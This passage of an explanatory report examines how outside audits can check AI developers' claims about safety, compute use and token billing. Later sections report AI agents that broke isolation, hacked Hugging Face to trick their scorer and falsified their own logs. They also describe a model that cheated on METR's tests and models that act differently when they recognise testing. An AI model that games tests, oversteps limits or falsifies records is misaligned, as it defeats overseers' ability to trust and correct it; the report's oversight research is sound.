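Supporters of voluntary pledges reply that a developer can be punished even if its pledge specifies no penalty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that publishing the commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to act against companies that break them.

The threat of FTC action is real but probably weak. To show deception, the FTC must prove that a statement was misleading, and it is hard to prove that controls weren't "robust" or that a company didn't "aim" to hold a meeting. Altman's promise of employee-level access would be easier to test, although OpenAI could reply that it has only completed the first phase. The FTC also usually can't use its general powers to fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.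 A developer might therefore expect little penalty for its first false claim.

Cato worries that the government might punish too freely, because the accord doesn't specify what sanctions it could impose or when. If officials punished honest companies they disliked, the false alarm rate would rise and the threat of punishment would deter less.

Developers have most reason to cite damage to their reputation as the penalty for breaking a pledge, and there is some history to test this against. In 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes a review that found progress a year later on security testing and watermarks for AI-generated content, but said public reporting of what systems can do needed more work. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked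 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies did some of what they had promised, but it isn't clear that they did it because of the pledge.

METR's November findings, a more recent test, appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, when bad publicity should have been especially damaging. Anthropic nevertheless let METR publish its conclusions, which suggests either that it valued a reputation for openness or that it didn't expect the criticism to do much harm. Going public could raise the stakes, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But those lawsuits protect investors against financial losses, and a false safety claim may not affect the share price until something goes wrong.

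Customers can punish a developer only for failures they know about, and Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers, who have more expertise, could charge lower premiums to companies that pass a credible assessment. However, they acknowledge that insurers would struggle with global rather than local harm, and that the incentive would need robust liability laws.

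The courts may turn out to be more of a threat. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state wins, the cost could be large. But the penalty would be for the incidents, not for lying, so it would give a developer a reason to keep quiet about incidents as well as to prevent them.

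For now, evaluators may face clearer legal limits than the developers they evaluate. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The accord gives nobody a comparable right to act against a developer that restricts its auditor.

### Audits that the law requires

Several US states have started to require audits that were previously voluntary. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the new laws, some of which the group's experts helped to shape.

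Illinois has gone furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, which the White House accord leaves open. The act makes an audit certain and much harder to cancel. The Coalition's summary lists no fine for a developer that fails an audit or misleads the auditor, and by the formula above, the law's deterrent effect depends heavily on the size of the fine.

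California has focused on auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the Coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to be audited, so the direct sanction falls on unregistered auditors. In Virginia, a commission is still studying how the state might license auditors.

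The European Union relies more on penalties. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access to the model. The Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model each year, so p is uncertain. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's voluntary code of practice also sets out when signatories need an independent assessment.

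A large fine can deter lying even when an audit might not expose it. If the developer in the example had a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which would be enough to deter the lie if there were about a 7% chance that the Commission would expose it and impose the full fine. With a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum would be about $30 million, which is less than the $100 million gain, so the fine wouldn't deter the lie even if exposure were certain. A cap based on turnover is therefore a stronger deterrent for big companies than for a small developer that hopes to grow quickly by making a false claim.

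Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require developers of the most advanced models to embed outside evaluators. If it passed, a developer could no longer dismiss the evaluators simply because it disliked their findings.

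## Can an auditor check how much computation an AI developer used or billed?

An auditor can expose a false claim only if it can measure what the claim describes. Compute is easier to measure than most of what AI developers make claims about, because it takes chips, time and electricity. Developers tell governments and the public how much compute they used to train a model. They also tell customers how much text a model processed for them, which determines the bill.

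As Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations became a common threshold. A developer near such a threshold gains by reporting less computation than it used, like a taxpayer underreporting income, while a developer billing for computation gains by reporting more, like the gutter contractor.

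### Adding up the chip-hours

Suppose a developer says its latest model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. An auditor can test this with compute accounting, which works like checking a contractor's timesheets. If his crew worked 80 hours last week and spent 70 of them on other houses, they can't have spent 40 on the gutter.

The auditor first works out how much the chips could have done. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give this formula for compute:

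peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in use. Suppose the developer has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 90 days they supply 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Next, the developer declares how it used those hours. It might list 60 million for training the model, 120 million for serving customers and 30 million for small experiments, with chips idle or under repair for the other 6 million. The training hours come to 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Crossing it would have taken about 9.4 million more hours, but only 6 million are not assigned to any workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as the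 final step of compute accounting, in which the data centre shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

The conclusion depends on the declared hours and speed being accurate. The run crossed the threshold if the developer spent 12 million of its "customer" hours on training, or if the hours were right but the chips ran at 50% utilisation instead of 40%. When nobody has measured utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a standard value or inferring the compute from power use. A standard value is too imprecise for a developer this close to the threshold. The auditor could assume the highest speed anyone could achieve, but then some honest developers would seem to have crossed the threshold.

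An auditor can test the declared hours by repeating some of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes this for training. The developer regularly saves the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and records the data used between saves. The auditor picks random pairs of consecutive saved versions, retrains from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the later one. The auditor only samples the run because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware differences add up.

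The developer doesn't have to show the auditor its secrets. It first hands over only short digital fingerprints of its files, called hashes, which would reveal any later change. It then loads the files onto a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor's tests run on this cluster, and only the results leave it.

This part of the plan has a serious gap. Shavit notes that researchers had already found ways to fake the records used in earlier versions of the method, and that nobody had a provably secure version. The developer must finalize its records before it knows which tests the auditor will run on them, which helps. The Japanese construction firms apparently adapted their bids to a collusion test, which shows why an auditor should keep those tests secret.

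### How many checks are enough

Suppose the developer's register has a million entries and 1% of them are false. A random check picks an honest entry with a probability of 0.99, so 300 checks pick only honest ones with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of picking at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks an auditor needs depends heavily on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the register, so 300 checks would work as well with a billion entries. If only 0.1% of entries are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

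This suits compute accounting because a large violation requires many false entries. If a developer hid 12 million training hours among 216 million, more than 5% of its register would be false, and 300 checks would select about 17 false entries on average.

The auditor still has to recognise a false entry when it checks one. If 1% of a developer's entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching the developer when re-running the work exposes every false entry tested, but a 78% chance when it exposes only half of them. Honest entries can also fail by accident. If one in a thousand does, 300 checks would wrongly flag 26% of honest developers, so a single failed check should lead to a closer look before any penalty.

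Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine to have a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run that used at least twice the permitted compute. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of part of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that explain them.

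Enforcing a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips. A limit 400 times higher would take only 60, because a bigger training run leaves traces on more chips. The number of inspections also grows with the number of chips. For ten million chips worldwide and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

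### Chips that nobody registered

An auditor who samples from a register cannot pick a chip that isn't on it. If the developer has another 15,000 chips in an undeclared building, those chips supply 32 million chip-hours over the same 90 days. Increasing the number of checks from 300 to 300,000 would not help the auditor find them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared uses and looking for undeclared ones as separate tasks. Undeclared work might run on known chips or in a hidden data centre. A cheat would choose the route with the lowest risk, so the weakest check largely determines the detection rate, d. If compute accounting catches 95% of cheats who use registered chips, but only one hidden data centre in five is found, d is closer to 20% than to 95%.

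Shavit proposes starting the register at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips, so an international body could count the chips as they left and record each new owner. But by then manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and governments may be unable to find some of them.

Chips can also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply, and a fast reply suggests that the chip is nearby. This works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips and that NVIDIA is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

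Inspectors who visit in person must check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and checking the credentials of whoever shows the inspectors around.

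Auditors will probably still miss very small clusters. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with less capacity than about eight H100s. Scher cites an estimate that researchers needed less capacity than that to develop around half of the new techniques in two leading models. Compute accounting can therefore limit large training runs, but not the small experiments that make later runs more efficient.

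### What the measuring methods can show

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Does it need the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips a developer owns, and where | Sales records exist, but no complete register | Not for sellers' records, but yes for inspections |
| Power readings | Whether a chip is probably training a model | Tests on single chips | Yes, for sensors inside the data centre |
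| Network taps | What data went in and out, for later re-running | Designs | Yes |
| Hardware guarantees | That a model took less than a stated amount of compute | Some parts exist, but not the whole system | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of an undeclared run | Available now | No |

*Readiness as of late 2026. A law or a condition on chip sales could take the place of consent.*

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip to tell training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models their classifier hadn't seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector prepared for disguises, but not for the one it faced, caught training at least 99% of the time.

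*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar idea to check whether a chip did what its owner declared, and it also relies on measurements from one chip. Checking a data centre with 100,000 chips would be much harder.

An auditor learns less from a single meter for a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five workloads that use power in the same rhythm as training but don't train a model. Three classifiers labelled every one of them as training at least 97% of the time. Because false alarms are so frequent for some kinds of work, a meter reading could justify an inspection but not a penalty.

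Network taps copy the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could re-run the work elsewhere and compare the results. The device has to cover every link to the outside. It wouldn't directly prevent a secret training run inside the building, but it would make the finished model harder to get out. Taps between the chips could reveal more, although Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

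The most ambitious idea is for chips to certify their own use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. These processors could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

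Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They also argued that physical access could often replace these methods, since inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues add that interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though these work only if somebody who knows about a secret run is willing to talk.

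Rented chips are easier to check than chips a developer owns, because the cloud company keeps its own record of the hours it billed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies add up each customer's compute and report it twice a year. These reports would resemble an employer's reports of income to the tax authority, and Danish taxpayers almost never understated income reported that way. But a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information. For a developer with its own data centres, the closest equivalents to the cloud company's records are probably electricity bills and the chip sellers' invoices.

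### Why payment per token rewards overcounting

Customers usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The provider, the company that runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the bill. The customer sees the finished text but not how the model produced it.

The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. "Morocco" might be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). If the model wrote it as one, the provider can bill for three, and the customer can't tell from the text. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that a fixed price per token gives providers a financial reason to misreport. An invented token brings in as much money as a real one and costs the provider almost nothing. A provider whose accurate bills would total $10 million a month could gain $500,000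 a month by overcounting tokens by 5%.

Charging by the character would remove the temptation to overstate token counts, because customers can count the characters in an answer themselves. But a provider could still pad costs by making its model write longer answers than customers need, and an audit of the token count wouldn't detect this because the extra tokens would be real.

Customers also pay for text they never see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be many times longer than the answer. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models return only a short summary of the reasoning, but OpenAI bills for all of it. Providers have legitimate reasons to hide the reasoning, such as making their models harder for competitors to copy, but customers then can't count even its characters.

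### Auditing a token count

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an audit by a trusted outsider who knows the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor sends the provider randomly chosen questions and receives the answers and the tokens the provider says the model used. The auditor then estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly the same text. To do this, the auditor has the model generate the text again several times, blocking any token that would change it, and corrects for the distortion this causes.

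The reported number of tokens minus this estimate is the evidence, E. One answer proves little, because an honest model sometimes splits a word in an unusual way. So the auditor keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λE)

The weight λ determines how much each answer counts. The auditor flags the provider once M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest false alarm rate the auditor will accept. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

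M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the provider is overcounting. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average and the bets are fair. With fair bets, the chance of ever turning $1 into more than $20 is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. So the auditor can keep asking questions without raising the false alarm rate above 5%, as long as λ is small enough that M never becomes negative.

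If the provider overcounts, the bets favour the auditor. Suppose λ is 0.07 and E is one token for every answer. M then grows by 7% with each answer and passes 20 after 45 answers. If E is three tokens, 16 answers are enough. Real answers vary more, but Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the test eventually detects any provider that keeps overcounting in the same way.

They tested the audit on simulated providers running three fairly small models with public weights. For each model, they audited an honest provider 150 times, with up to 100 questions per audit, and never raised a false alarm. By the same arithmetic as for the register, that result suggests a false alarm rate below about 2%. When the provider added up to three tokens per answer, the audit detected it after fewer than about 70 answers.

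Nobody has yet reported a test on a real commercial provider. The proofs assume that the auditor has the model's true probabilities. Anyone can obtain these if the weights are public, but otherwise the provider must grant access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The auditor also needs to see the text, so it can't use this method on reasoning that the provider hides. In May 2026 Hoque and colleagues reported weaknesses in three token-auditing frameworks, including this one.

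The auditor can also check old bills if customers have saved their answers and the reported tokens. A provider that starts counting honestly when the audit is announced could therefore still be caught for misreporting on earlier bills. Audits of previous returns had the same advantage in the earlier tax experiment.

### What a pledge to be audited adds

For a model with public weights, a pledge to allow billing audits adds little because customers can already hire an auditor. With a private model, the pledge could give the auditor the probabilities it needs, raising the detection rate from almost nothing to a useful level. Such an audit should be cheap because it needs only a few dozen answers, and it may expose the overcharging of every customer whose tokens the provider counts the same way. Hoque and colleagues would go further and have a third party re-run requests, or use another source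 of evidence that the provider doesn't control.

A pledge about training compute is most useful if the developer makes it before training starts. The auditor can re-run segments of the training only if the developer saved them, and a developer that has promised nothing may delete them to free up storage. Shavit suggests that companies could already publish hashes of the records of their large training runs. That would make it harder for a company to change its account of a declared run later, but it wouldn't rule out undeclared runs.

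The pledge should also include a full list of the developer's chips, which the auditor can compare with sellers' records. The auditor should choose its sample only after the developer has finalized its records. The White House accord provides for audits of internal controls but includes none of these measures.

A pledge can guarantee that an audit takes place, but without good measurements the audit may still be unlikely to detect a false claim. If a false claim about compute is worth $100 million, like the false safety claim in the earlier example, and the audit has a 95% chance of exposing it, a penalty of about $105 million is enough to deter it. If the developer can move the work to unregistered chips, where the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to be $2 billion.

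The penalty Belfield describes, barring developers that break the rules from acquiring large numbers of advanced chips, might be large enough. But someone would still have to discover the violation. Until auditors have a reliable way to find unregistered chips, they can certify only that the registered chips stayed within the limit.

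## What can an outside audit establish about a safety claim?

Some safety claims are as easy to check as a contractor's timesheet, while others are more like his assurance that the gutter will never leak. Suppose a developer makes four statements about a new model:

- Its safety team reviewed the model before release.
- The model solved 12 out of 100 problems in a test of hacking skill.
- A filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with hacking, if they resemble the requests in a published test set.
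- The model is safe to use.

An auditor can check a developer's claim that it held a safety review against minutes, file dates and interviews with the people who supposedly took part. If the review never happened, the developer would have to forge the records to pass this check and get several employees to confirm the false account.

To check the test score, the auditor can repeat the test and read the original logs. If the model solves 15 problems the second time, chance could easily explain the difference from the published score, but it wouldn't explain a score of 40. The auditor might also find in the logs that the developer ran the test five times and published only the lowest score, which makes the model look least dangerous.

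The auditor can test the filter because the claim includes the conditions under which it applies. If he writes 1,000 new requests of the same kind, about ten should get through if the filter blocks 99%, as claimed, and about fifty if it blocks only 95%. An auditor who rejects the claim when twenty or more get through will reject an accurate claim less than 1% of the time, and will almost never accept the claim if the filter blocks only 95%.

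No comparable test can settle whether the model is safe to use. A filter that blocks 99% of hacking requests still lets through 10,000 in a million, and people can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the auditor can check whether the developer believed its own claim. If the developer's staff had logged several serious incidents the week before it made the claim, it would struggle to argue that nobody knew of a problem.

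### Lies and honest mistakes

A developer that has honestly misjudged its own model isn't misreporting, and the threat of a penalty can't deter a mistake the developer doesn't know it is making. At most, the threat might make the developer test more thoroughly before publishing, much as Medicare's audits led hospitals to buy software for checking admissions, but it might also make the developer publish less.

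To distinguish a lie from a mistake, an auditor needs records of what the developer knew when it made the claim. Without these records, the auditor has to either let some lies go unpunished or punish some developers for honest mistakes.

Audits can still find honest mistakes, and a developer that wants to fix them has reason to help the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by US and British government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release.

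### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from more than twenty other organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, assess AI developers, so they have an interest in more auditing. The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

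| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, compute records, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
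| 3: high | Years | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, and sites that inspectors visit at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

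*The cost estimates are very rough.*

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare written policies with actual decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at these two levels to be better at finding errors than fraud. A company that is certain to face a level 1 audit (p = 1) could therefore still expect to get away with a deliberate lie, because the audit is unlikely to detect it (d is low).

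The paper gives a sample conclusion for each level. At level 1, the auditor reports that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor confirms the company's test results and its compliance with its own release procedure. The samples for the top two levels concern undisclosed training and compliance with agreed restrictions. The auditor does not conclude in any of the samples that a system is safe in use.

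In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators then had the same access as ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They suggested levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Practice has moved towards level 2 since then. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and of how OpenAI intervened. But OpenAI controls which staff Apollo can speak to, which makes it harder to compare the company's policies with what its employees do.

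An accurate audit can also mislead if it covers the wrong thing. An auditor might approve a company's best-known public model while employees use a riskier version internally, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine the whole company and that their conclusions should lapse when important facts change. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports looking beyond released products, because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

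### One test, three results

A test result can be hard to interpret even when nobody has lied about it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

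METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. An auditor who didn't trust OpenAI's scores would have had much less evidence.

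A developer could truthfully quote 11 hours to look safe or 270 to impress customers, and repeating the test wouldn't show either figure to be false. To prevent this selective reporting, the developer and the auditor would have to agree on the scoring rule before the test, and also publish the results under other rules if the results differ this much.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and it answered questions about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation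 as robust formal oversight.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, so an auditor may see better behaviour than customers will. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said such recognition was no longer visible in newer models.

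An audit is much less likely to catch a model misbehaving if the model can recognise most of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks in ordinary use. If it behaves the same way in tests, 300 tests have a 99.8% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 45%. Running 3,000 tests would bring the chance back to 99.8%. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would catch it.

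This makes lying safer for a developer that knows about the misbehaviour and hides it. In the earlier example of a false safety claim worth $100 million, the penalty needed to deter the lie would rise from about $100 million to $220 million. But the same tests may have misled both the developer and the auditor. The claim would then be an honest mistake, which no penalty could have deterred.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported other incidents. A future model that misbehaved much less would be harder to interpret, because it might either be better behaved or have learned to avoid detection. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol already showed considerable awareness of the test environment. It argued that tests before release can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so requires deep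 access to a company's internal systems.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected an audit. Steinhardt objected that reviewing random samples of real use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. A model has less reason to act as if it were being tested during real use, but sampling that use can reveal a danger only after people have faced it.

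### Can tests predict behaviour in use?

Some evaluators doubt that tests would predict how models behave in use, even if models never recognised that they were being tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to learn much about behaviour in other settings from tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system or a group of interacting agents, because more things can affect the outcome.

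Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and received four. Several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. SecureBio therefore tested less, so a clean result would have covered fewer dangers.

Tests are still useful despite these doubts. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. A test that finds a dangerous ability is hard to dismiss, since a model can't show an ability it lacks, but a test that finds nothing is less convincing.

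### Auditing controls and records

An audit of a developer's controls is useful even if nobody can predict what its model will do. Suppose the developer says it monitors its AI agents and stops any that try to break into other computers. The auditor can read the alerts, check how quickly staff responded and find out whether anyone had switched the monitor off. The auditor could also insert records of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags, as the researchers in the laptop experiment planted a fault before judging the repairs.

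This kind of audit can expose a false claim that a control exists or that staff use it. It can't show that the control will stop every future failure, and a company may perfectly follow procedures that are too weak. Brundage and colleagues note that people often expect a financial audit to guarantee there is no fraud, though auditors promise much less. Readers could easily misunderstand an AI audit in the same way unless the auditor clearly states what it covered.

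Auditors can't judge controls from documents alone. Chiodo argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. In an October proposal quoted in Mother Jones, METR says outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors in a company was a recipe for "cultural capture", because they may become reluctant to criticise their new colleagues. Koivula and Tlaie proposed rotating assessors, which might help.

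Developers often object that such access would expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies in the institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property but still give safety assessors access. Secrecy may justify restricting what auditors publish or take with them, but it is a weaker reason for keeping them out.

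### What outsiders learned at OpenAI

The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's records after an incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

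The auditors spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't use the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used roughly $400,000 worth.

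OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they couldn't solve in the permitted way, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. A test of OpenAI's released products would probably not have revealed any of this.

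Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the records OpenAI gave them were complete. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196 transcripts that a simple search had found of agents that used the board. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Checking the transcripts against the board provides stronger evidence than either set of records alone, although both came from OpenAI.

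Some agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. The investigators found no subtler falsification but couldn't rule it out. The AI agents that did much of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

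OpenAI's control over the scope was probably a bigger limitation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at 7–13 July, though its own report covered what happened before and after the attack. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and whether its planned fixes would be adequate. OpenAI says it hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't vouch for it.

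OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the outsiders' report. The outsiders stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also suggested other changes, and the outsiders revised some of the emphasis and tone in response. Readers therefore have good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but not that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

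Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have outsiders lead these investigations, or at least review them. A reliable log would help an auditor check later safety claims. To deny an incident later, a developer would have to omit it from the log when it happened and hope that no employee or other record contradicted the omission.
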